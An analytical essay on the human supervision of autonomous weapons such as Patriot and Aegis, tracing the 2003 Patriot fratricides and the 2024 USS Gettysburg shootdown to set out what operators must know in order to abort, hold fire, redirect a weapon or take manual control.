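# What operators must know to intervene when autonomous weapons exceed their competence

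## Autonomous weapons, their design limits and the operator's task

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Warships have carried such weapons since at least 1980, when the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles and aircraft, entered service. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how, during an engagement, the Phalanx searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input. Most weapons of this kind have so far targeted missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians, but machine learning is widening the range of targets and settings. In February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a drone that loiters over an area and can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without a radio link.

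Many autonomous weapons have an operator, a person or crew who supervises the weapon and can stop it, redirect it or take control. The operator matters most when the weapon meets a situation its designers did not prepare it for.

The definition above comes from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons in the American armed forces. It distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected, such as one particular formation of tanks, while an autonomous weapon finds its own targets within a general class. States still dispute how law should define autonomous weapons, and according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN talks in November left open whether any future measures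 will be legally binding.

The definition does not require a weapon to use artificial intelligence or to operate without a human, though people often assume it does. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper date from the 1970s and use no AI, yet meet the definition. A weapon with an override is still autonomous, because the override does not change its ability to choose targets. The directive calls autonomous weapons "operator-supervised" if they are designed to let operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed.

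### Approving an engagement and vetoing one

Engineers call the operator's role supervisory control, meaning that the machine acts by itself while a human sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who contrasted this arrangement with direct teleoperation, where a human drives the machine from a distance. In Sheridan's scheme, a sensor, a controller and an actuator form a circuit that can run without a human. A longer circuit laid over this one lets a human monitor, operate or reprogram the machine.

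An operator supervising a weapon either must approve each engagement or can only veto it. Military writers usually describe the human as "in the loop" in the first arrangement and "on the loop" in the second. If the operator does nothing, whether because of distraction, confusion or a broken radio link, the weapon does not fire under the first arrangement but does under the second.

The same hardware can work either way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, who can step in if something goes wrong, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on every engagement. Procedure determined the operator's role, and a commander under pressure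 could presumably change it.

Wilson and colleagues distrust all "loop" terminology. Describing a human as "on the loop" conveys that someone could intervene, but not what that person can see or whether intervening would have any effect. This objection is serious for fast weapons. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US military, says that when a machine works too fast or handles too much data for manual management, nobody should expect the human on the loop to catch an error before it happens. The human may still be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the US definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which assumes that the operator can intervene before the weapon causes unacceptable damage. The two are compatible only if the damage from the first error is acceptable.

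### How a weapon passes its design limits

A weapon's design limits are the conditions of target, environment, sensor quality and communications within which its makers built and tested it to work. The way a weapon selects targets helps explain how it can end up outside those limits. On the usual account, which Sari sets out, it compares sensor data with a target profile that humans fixed in advance. For a gun like Phalanx, the profile includes speed and angle of approach, and the operators set the minimum and maximum values. The weapon checks whether an object matches the profile but has no separate test for whether it is an enemy, and Schraagen notes that guns like Phalanx will destroy a friendly target that fits the criteria.

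An autonomous weapon most obviously exceeds its design limits when it encounters an unfamiliar target or scene. Engineers call a system brittle when it performs well inside its design limits and badly just outside them. Schraagen gives the example of a self-driving car that brakes hard for pigeons a human driver would expect to fly off, and is hit by the car behind. The car detects the birds correctly but misinterprets the situation. Schraagen also cites David Woods, who studies how people and machines fail together, on the gap between demonstrations and real use. Almost any system looks capable under sufficiently idealised conditions. War probably widens that gap, since the enemy is working to make conditions less ideal. This is an argument by analogy, and Schraagen's chapter also reports Ukrainian drones attacking in autonomous mode, so such weapons do function in war. However, reports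 of their use seldom include how often they hit the wrong thing.

Degraded sensors take the weapon past its limits less noticeably. Smoke, rain, sea clutter or battle damage reduces the usable data, so the weapon compares what it detects with the target profile using less evidence than the designers assumed.

A false track can do the same even when the sensors work perfectly. A track is the weapon's running record of one object's position and movement. The weapon may build a track from a false echo or mislabel a real aircraft. Such errors contributed to American Patriot missile batteries shooting down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

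An enemy can also cause the error deliberately. Jamming overwhelms a sensor or radio link with noise, while spoofing feeds it false but believable signals. The National Academies make a similar distinction for attacks on information networks, between obvious attacks, such as shutting down a trusted sensor, and subtler attacks on the integrity of the data. The subtler attacks are worse for an operator because the operator keeps trusting the display.

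The last route requires no technical fault. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones should now hunt for individual tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation. Each tank fits the target profile, and every sensor works. But the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, and the drones cannot detect that the mission has changed since activation. Just Security uses the case to discuss command responsibility, but it also shows that some of the knowledge operators need to intervene must come from outside the weapon.

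The Department of Defense's definition of failure includes malfunctions, jamming, spoofing, decoys, human error and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Under this definition, a weapon can fail even when it does exactly what its makers built it to do, if nobody foresaw the situation.

### Limits that the weapon announces and limits that it misses

The same directive requires a weapon to break off an engagement or get further input from its operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the intended time, area and other constraints. This is practical for some limits. A weapon can compare its position with a boundary on a map, check a clock, measure the strength of a signal or detect that a radio link has failed. When one of these values crosses a threshold, the weapon can stop and sound an alert. The operator then knows that something is wrong, but may not know what.

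Other limits do not show up in the weapon's own data. If a friendly aircraft fits the profile of a hostile missile, the match looks the same as a correct one. Similarly, a well-made spoof looks like a genuine signal. The National Academies discuss AI systems that would model their own performance and limitations and alert humans when they need to step in, but in 2022 they listed this as a question for research. Even a system that did this well would be limited to what the machine measures.

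A display that shows no warning may mean that the weapon is within its design limits, or that it has exceeded them without detecting it. In the second case, only the operator is left to notice the problem, and must do so by comparing the display with another source, such as a flight schedule, a radio call or another unit's radar.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats "last mile" targeting, which takes over when a drone loses contact with its operator, as a class of its own. Without that contact, the drone cannot alert the operator.

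### What an operator can do

An intervention is any human act that changes what the weapon is about to do, and some interventions demand much more of the operator than others. The easiest is an abort, which ends a single engagement and takes one command and a well-founded doubt about one target. An abort may still be impossible once the weapon has fired, because nobody can recall a burst of shells, and a missile in flight responds only if its makers gave it a way to receive the command.

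Holding fire, in the ordinary sense, stops the weapon from starting new engagements but lets it keep tracking. This is a harder decision for the operator because a doubt about one track suspends the defence against all the others. Holding fire during a real attack is also a mistake, possibly a fatal one, and the Department of Defense states explicitly that reducing the risk of failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

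Redirecting the weapon, by giving it a different target, area or set of mission parameters, is harder still because the operator must know what the right engagement is as well as what is wrong with the current one. A draft before the UN talks in September 2026, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2026), would allow only humans to change the target and mission parameters. It also calls for the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

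Manual control comes last. The operator takes over the machine's work at the machine's speed, which requires both a full picture of the situation and practice. This is hardly feasible against a missile a few seconds from the ship. Schraagen mentions that crews of close-in guns can also physically disable a gun that has stopped responding to commands. This cruder measure requires little understanding, but it leaves the ship without its last defence.

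### Situational awareness

An operator's ability to pick the right intervention depends on situational awareness (SA). The standard account comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1988 divided SA into three levels. At level 1, perception, a person notices the relevant facts. At level 2, comprehension, the person understands what those facts mean for the task. At level 3, projection, the person foresees what will happen next. Each level builds on the one below.

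In a hypothetical case, a missile battery defending an airbase can fire without its operator's approval, but the operator can veto an engagement. A track appears 40 kilometres away, flying straight at the base at 250 metres per second, and does not answer the battery's electronic identification query. The weapon labels it a cruise missile. An operator with level 1 SA has noticed all of this, and also that the battery is in automatic mode and will fire once the track comes within 30 kilometres.

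To comprehend the situation, the operator also needs context. Ten minutes earlier, a friendly jet reported damage and a dead transponder, the device that answers identification queries. The jet is due back about now on this heading, and it could well be flying at this speed. An operator who connects these facts understands that the "missile" label may be wrong and that the weapon cannot distinguish the jet from a missile, because both fit its profile.

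At level 3 the operator projects how the situation will develop. The track will cover the ten kilometres to the firing line in 40 seconds. If the battery waits until the track is 15 kilometres away, the operator gains another minute to identify it by radio or by eye. If it is a missile, one minute will then remain before it strikes the base. This projection gives an uneasy operator a specific option, which is to hold fire now and decide again at 15 kilometres.

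The operator could fail at any of these points. A crew can also fail even when one member has the information it needs. The National Academies stress that each member needs the awareness that his or her own role requires, so it does not help if the radio operator knows about the damaged jet but the person with the veto does not.

An error at a lower level can cause errors at higher ones. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), an overcomplicated display gave the controllers the false impression that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and the crew trusted the system's identification of it as a fighter. People gave the order to fire, and they expected an attack because they had reasoned sensibly from wrong information at the first level.

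The broader evidence that situation awareness (SA) matters is good, if a little one-sided. The National Academies cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies, some on military operations and military aviation, in which SA predicted performance. That figure includes only studies that found a link, so readers can't tell from it how many others looked for one and found none.

An operator's situational awareness has to cover the weapon as well as the airspace. Puscas writes that with enough of it, an operator can realise that a situation is outside what the automation can handle, or that the automation is performing incorrectly. Operators are needed most in the cases the weapon handles worst, which tend to come after a long period in which they have had little to do. One expert whom Puscas interviewed described command centres where nothing happens for a long time and then something suddenly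 does. The expert thought it was difficult to make sense of the situation at that point, however good the interface. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. When automation fails, people who were monitoring a task respond more slowly and less well than people who were doing it.

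## Failures of intervention in air defence: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group and narrowly missed another. Each time, someone had the authority to stop the engagement and did not use it. The Patriot cases are better evidence about autonomous weapons, because Patriot in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, whereas on the *Gettysburg* a captain decided to fire.

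### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is a ground-based system that defends against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Its radar detects objects and its computer classifies them. The crew in the control station then has to decide whether each object is a valid target, using information the computer lacks, such as knowledge of friendly flights.

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that how much the crew's decision matters depends on the system's mode. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

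John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer ran the battle with almost no human involvement, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in cluttered airspace where a computer is much more likely to misidentify something. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that units should not use automatic mode.

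The Army changed its mind about automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step of an engagement. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but no shootdowns. The Army was pleased with Patriot after the war and, in Hawley's view, trusted automatic mode more than the evidence justified. The mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence the computer's reasoning, short of stopping an engagement altogether.

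### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were flying back from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. The first returned safely. A Patriot battery guarding the base shot down the second and killed both crew members.

*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) summarises the American and British inquiries. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. Such a missile would have been heading for the battery's own radar, so the battery fired in self-defence, which the rules permitted. The crew also had no friendly reply from the aircraft, probably because its identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder was not working.

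Two facts might have made the Patriot crew doubt the system's identification of the track as an anti-radiation missile. Nobody expected such missiles in that area, which the crew could have known before the alarm. Two Tornados were also on their way home, but the crew could have learned this only from outside the battery. The British inquiry found that the battery lacked communications equipment and so did not have the widest available picture of the airspace around it. Even a crew with good reason to doubt the track would therefore have had little means of checking it.

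Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, writes that a deliberate pause could have let the computer correct its classification or given the crew time to check the track by other means. This is plausible, but if the missile had been real, the battery might have lost its radar while the crew waited. Shukla does not say how many seconds the crew had, so it is hard to judge whether they had time for a useful pause. Hawley blames reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns in 2003, but does not say which mode this battery was in. The Tornado shootdown is good evidence that Patriot could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile and that an isolated crew could fail to correct the mistake. It is weaker evidence about whether a veto protects less well than a requirement to approve each shot.

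### The F/A-18 and the order to bring launchers to ready

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before it fired again. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Patriot could still track and choose targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. In effect, commanders had added a human approval step to a weapon that otherwise needed none. However, that approval was given as a command about launchers, which included neither a target nor the word "fire".

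The second shootdown happened under this arrangement. By Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference with the radar caused Patriot to report an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the computer had already classified the false track as a valid target, so the first available launcher fired.

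The false track alone would have sent the missile towards an empty point in the sky. But Patriot's newer missile, the PAC-3, destroys its target by colliding with it, and turns on its own seeker for the final approach. Instead of a ballistic missile, the seeker found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

The director was wrong about both the threat and the state of the weapon. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The director seems to have expected another chance to decide once the launchers were ready, but under the standby arrangement, readying the launchers allowed the batteries to fire without a further decision. Human-factors researchers use the term mode awareness for knowing what state a system is in and what it will do next in that state. Mode awareness would probably have prevented the launch, even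 with the false track still on the screen, because the director did not yet want to fire.

The last chance to intervene was to abort the missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry recommended a general officer reprimand for the director's failure to do so, arguing that enough evidence had been available after launch to justify ending the engagement. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how foreseeable it was. The crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do, in an organisation that widely believed Patriot's engagements were reliable. Hawley also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18.

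The dispute is difficult to settle because Hawley does not set out the evidence the board relied on. The board could reply that an unintended launch was reason enough to abort, whether or not the director knew about the F/A-18, but this works only if the director doubted the track. To someone who believed that a ballistic missile was on its way, an accidental shot at it would have seemed lucky, and aborting the shot reckless. The false track therefore undermined the abort as well as the original decision, and Hawley's case seems stronger on this point.

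### Two shootdowns in eleven engagements

Two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the 2003 war hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. Hawley calls all eleven "ballistic missile engagements", but also says that Patriot mistook one of the aircraft, a Tornado, for an anti-radiation missile, so "engagements" is the safer term.

Eleven engagements is a small sample. Treating them as independent trials with the same risk gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%, and even 2% is a high risk for friendly pilots. The figure also covers only occasions when Patriot fired. It excludes any cases in which the system mislabelled a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire, so it cannot measure how good the crews were at intervening.

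It also does not follow that Patriot should have stayed in semi-automatic mode. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, call the number of friendly-fire engagements unacceptable but credit the automatic mode with successful engagements of ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars. They consider modern air defence too fast and complex to manage without automation. Hawley's later paper adds that operators can trust a weapon too little. In an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, a crew that insists on checking everything may let some through.

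### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence, asked how to make operators vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's laboratory investigated at Vane's request.

Hawley faults the Army more than the individual operators. In Hawley's account, the Army trusted Patriot naively, did not prepare crews to oversee it, and treated supervising an automated weapon as much the same as operating one by hand. After the 1991 war, it used less experienced crews and trained them less. The Army's own board criticised that training for favouring "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley argues that such training makes crews brittle in the same way as the software, because they can handle only the situations they have rehearsed.

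On this view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated weapon. American rules required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. Hawley writes that decision makers often considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console.

Hawley reached much of this diagnosis before the 2003 failures, which is an unusual point in its favour. The 2005 paper began as an unpublished 1992 paper urging the Army to be cautious with automatic mode. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley is the only source for that remark and has an obvious interest in it. Hawley also concedes that human-factors research is much better at predicting what kinds of error people will make than how many they will make or when.

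The causes of these failures are clearer than how to prevent them. Better training would presumably have helped, and experiments on automation and awareness support the claim that supervising is a different task from operating. But Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, and considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If that is right, some failures will occur however well operators are trained.

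### What changed after the Patriot shootdowns

In the fastest change, the US Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but undermined the defence against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can obtain permission. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

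The Army also accepted that Patriot is not always right, which Hawley regards as perhaps the most important change. It added oversight of engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught operators to check the system's classifications by querying it. But it did not make training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making similar errors, especially when events departed from the script.

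### What the *Gettysburg*'s crew had to work with

The *Gettysburg* carries Aegis, a highly automated combat system that combines data from radar, IFF and other sources into one picture. On the night of the shootdown that picture was faulty, but it was the captain who decided to fire. The case is therefore evidence of how a crew loses situational awareness and fails to recover it, not of how an autonomous weapon behaves. It is still relevant to such weapons because an operator with a veto would depend on similar displays.

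The cruiser was the air defence commander for the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts, which faced missiles and drones from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. On 4 December 2025 the Navy released a redacted investigation. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the failure to insufficient integrated training and a lack of both cohesion across the group and "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that crew members speak up, and keep speaking up, when they think a colleague or superior is making a mistake.

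USS Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, according to investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that before that, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning the air strike the carrier launched on the evening of 21 December. Shukla, who worked from the redacted investigation, writes that the crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defending fighters and the zones where fighters and ship-launched missiles would share the airspace.

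The crew relied mainly on IFF and Link 16 to tell friendly aircraft from threats. Link 16 is a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. Both systems had been failing for weeks. Shukla counts an average of eleven IFF faults a day in the week before the shootdown, and five failures and resets in the last five hours. The crew did not report those five failures up the chain of command, although the strike group's orders required working IFF. The faults were intermittent, and investigators quoted by TWZ describe out-of-date IFF data and IFF returns that did not match tracks from another sensor network.

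An intermittent fault is especially misleading because a missing reply looks the same whether the aircraft is hostile or the equipment is broken. Suppose, for illustration, that a working system gets replies from 98% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. A missile is then 50 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no reply. If faults block half of the friendly replies, the missile is only about twice as likely to give none. A crew that does not know about the faults will treat a missing reply as much stronger evidence of a missile than it is.

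### From the strike to the first missile

Times are in GMT, three hours behind local time, so the shootdown that the Navy dates to 22 December falls on 21 December here. The *Gettysburg* lost Link 16 at 18:15, two minutes before the strike aircraft took off. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the link did not return until just after 21:00. The Houthis responded to the strike sooner than the crew expected, and the strike group reassigned some strike aircraft to defence. The reassignment surprised the cruiser's captain, who called superiors to voice concern.

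All the strike aircraft had landed by 21:51, but some fighters, refuelling aircraft and an E-2D radar plane were still in the air. Observers on the *Gettysburg* believed every friendly aircraft had landed.

While the remaining jets were returning, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information centre. The new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). The cruiser had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The E-2D overhead was having radar trouble too. The crew might have managed any one of these problems alone, but together they removed several of the sources the crew could have used to check the others.

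At 23:23 the cruiser detected two F/A-18F Super Hornets on their way to land on the *Truman*. The displays showed them as "unknown", and the team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had been firing that evening. Shukla puts the first launch at 23:24 and the second about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times places both launches between 23:25 and 23:26. On either account, the crew had at most about two minutes between detection and the first shot. The leading jet was then descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its two crew members ejected before the missile hit.

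The investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The most important thing the crew did not know was that its means of recognising friendly aircraft had failed. If it had known, it could have avoided firing at the two jets even without recognising them, because the absence of a friendly signal would have been a reason to check by voice. The investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team "was unable to help him regain it".

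### Who could have stopped the *Gettysburg*

People outside the cruiser had better information than its crew. Watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to investigators quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), but they did not act on that information forcefully enough.

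Their silence was dangerous because the strike group used "command by negation", under which subordinate commanders act on their own authority unless a superior overrules them. The admiral's staff was in much the same position as the operator of a Patriot in automatic mode, since the engagement would go ahead if they did nothing. Shukla argues that this arrangement suits a force whose systems all work, and that known faults in IFF and data links called for tighter control.

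At 23:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the staff had been treating as a missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have overruled the cruiser, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

Most of the five-minute delay came too late to matter for the second jet, because the two launches were only about 40 seconds apart. Investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, which would have required someone to recognise the error and get an order through in that time. Even a prompt order might have failed, since TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard. The rest of the delay left a third Super Hornet at risk. The cruiser tracked it but did not fire on it.

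Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy published its findings. He writes that one operator on the *Gettysburg* received a friendly IFF reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when it detected the jet again, someone identified it as a missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but did not insist.

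Eyer does not name sources, and the Navy's summary confirms none of these details, though they fit its finding about weak backup. If they are true, the crew's problem was more a failure to get information to the captain than a lack of it.

### The second missile

Accounts of the second missile differ, which matters because an abort from the ship would have been a successful intervention. The Washington Times writes that the missile "deactivated before impact", which could suggest that the ship aborted it.

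The aircrew's account suggests that the missile missed. The pilot and weapons officer told investigators that they accelerated with afterburners and watched the missile's motor burn out. The missile then passed one or two plane-lengths behind them, shaking the aircraft, and fell into the sea. Shukla puts the burnout five seconds before the missile passed. The Aviationist puts the distance at 100 feet, which matches the aircrew's estimate because a Super Hornet is about 60 feet long. The Navy calls the event a near miss, and none of these accounts includes an abort command. "Deactivated" probably refers loosely to the motor burning out. The second crew most likely survived through its own flying and some luck, without help from the cruiser.

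### Responsibility and repairs

The investigators judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the "totality of information available". Hawley's objection to the Patriot reprimand applies here too. Investigators can gather all of this over several months, but the captain had about two minutes and a team that was relaying incorrect information.

The criticism is fairer in this case because part of the problem was visible well before those two minutes. The logbook recorded the IFF faults, and the ship's officers could have warned each new watch about them or asked for tighter control over firing. The investigators also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them outside the captain's control, had limited the captain's options. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that they found fault throughout the chain of command,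 including too much reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment problems and limited proficiency.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and introduced 15 training initiatives. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", beyond the *Gettysburg* and other cruisers.

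## What an operator must know before intervening

The crew of the *Gettysburg* most needed to know that its means of recognising friendly aircraft had failed. A different decision would have required different facts, so a useful list of requirements has to start from the decision. Goal-directed task analysis is a method for building such a list. In *Determining SA Requirements*, Endsley describes it as working from the operator's goals to the decisions those goals involve, and then to the information each decision requires.

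### From goals to information

Endsley and Rodgers (1994) give a detailed example from civil aviation in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, which analyses the work of controllers who direct aircraft between airports. They started from an existing list of the controllers' tasks. To prompt the memories of eight experienced controllers, they replayed one or two real incidents to each, and interviewed each for an hour and a half. They checked the results against videotapes of simulated traffic, because experts tend to overgeneralise when they describe their own work.

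To keep aircraft apart, an air traffic controller must judge whether any two will come too close. This requires knowing each aircraft's position, altitude and speed (level 1), how the current distance between them compares with the permitted minimum (level 2), and what that distance will be at later points on their routes (level 3). Level 2 also includes how accurate the readings are.

Analysts using this method list what the operator would ideally know, whether or not any current system provides it, so they can find gaps that a study of existing displays would miss. The U.S. Army Research Institute has used it for platoon leaders in urban combat, and *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) makes it the first step in designing displays for people who supervise robot swarms.

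The goals for operators of autonomous weapons could come from Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which divides the operator's work into guiding, observing and terminating. Operators guide a weapon by authorising updates or adjustments that keep it in line with the law and the commander's intent. They observe its behaviour in real time, and they terminate engagements that risk breaking the law or departing from the mission. The article also warns against expecting too much of operators, who in some ways have the least control of anyone involved, because designers have already chosen the software and interface, and commanders have decided where and for how long to use the weapon.

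*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues that American policy should not fixate on what operators can do after activation. On this view, humans control an autonomous weapon by designing it, giving it a mission and choosing when and where to use it. If so, planners and commanders must have most of the necessary knowledge.

Good planning reduces what an operator has to work out later. A weapon confined to an empty stretch of sea needs less supervision than one near an airport. But planners can use only what they know before activation, and a friendly jet may lose its transponder an hour afterwards. Deveraux also treats defence against incoming missiles as a separate case, a form of teamwork between humans and machines. The argument is therefore weaker for air-defence weapons, where operators have most often had to intervene.

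### Five kinds of knowledge

The first kind of knowledge concerns the outside situation, including possible targets, friendly forces, civilians and weather. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher) summarises studies of how experienced US Navy personnel judge whether an aircraft is a threat. The studies identified 18 cues, and a participant typically used 6 to 13 of them. The six most important, in order, were the aircraft's origin, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to an airline route, and its radar emissions. A ship's sensors cannot supply all of these, since intelligence reports and airline routes, for example, must come from other sources.

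The operator must also know which mode the machine is in, what it will do next if nobody acts, and what would trigger that action. Much of the early research on mode awareness concerned airline pilots. In a study for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) examined pilots' understanding of their flight computers. People make a mode error when they give a command that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another, as happened before the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003. To avoid this, an operator must know both the current mode and what each command does in it. For AI systems, the National Academies would add the system's goals, its confidence and the validity of its underlying data.

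Third, the operator must know why the machine is failing, at least well enough to tell which of its outputs are still reliable. This rarely requires an engineer's explanation. Two different faults can look identical on the first track. If a chance echo has made the weapon mislabel one aircraft, the operator can abort that engagement and carry on. If the identification equipment has failed, every "unknown" label on the screen is suspect, and the next engagement may be just as wrong.

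Fourth, the operator needs to know the mission and the rules in force. Armed forces that delegate decisions rely on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) explains that the commander's intent lets subordinates act without waiting for new orders. In the earlier example of drones sent against a tank formation that then scattered, the right intervention depends on the purpose of the attack. If the commander wanted to stop the tanks from reaching a bridge, scattering them may have been enough, and the operator can recall the drones. If the commander wanted to destroy the tanks before they could regroup, the operator has a reason to redirect the drones, provided the rules allow it.

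Endsley and Rodgers left fixed rules and procedures out of their analysis because air traffic controllers learn these in training, but they included current restrictions and changes to standard procedures. The same division works for weapons. A crew should arrive knowing the general rules on firing, but someone has to tell it when that day's orders have moved a safe corridor for friendly aircraft.

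Finally, the operator must know how much time and which options remain. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) designed a prototype display for Navy commanders that showed whether an aircraft could already attack the ship and whether the ship could attack the aircraft. It also showed which responses the crew had made, which remained, and the best period for each. Waiting can be an option. In a scenario from *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), an officer protecting a camp can postpone a decision when the system reports that people are too far away to assess.

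### How the requirement changes with the intervention

An operator does not need all five kinds of knowledge in full for every intervention.

| Kind of knowledge | Abort one engagement | Hold all fire | Redirect the weapon | Take manual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside situation | A credible doubt about one target | Other threats within reach | The right target or area, and who else is there | A full and current picture |
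| Mode and intentions | Whether the weapon has fired, and what an abort will do | Which engagements will stop, and what restarts them | How the weapon will apply the new instruction | Which functions remain automatic |
| Cause of the failure | Usually unnecessary | Whether the fault affects one track or many | Whether the fault would affect the new target too | Which sensors and controls still work |
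| Mission and rules | Authority to abort | What the weapon is protecting | The commander's intent and limits on targets | Intent, limits and the rules for each shot |
| Time and options | The last moment an abort can work | How long the defence can stay silent | Time to enter and carry out the change | Whether a human can do the task fast enough |

These entries follow from the tasks themselves, and interviews with weapon crews would no doubt refine them.

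To abort, an operator needs a credible doubt, based on a specific fact that would be surprising if the system had identified the target correctly, such as a supposed missile climbing slowly along an airline route. General unease about automation is not enough, because it applies equally to every target.

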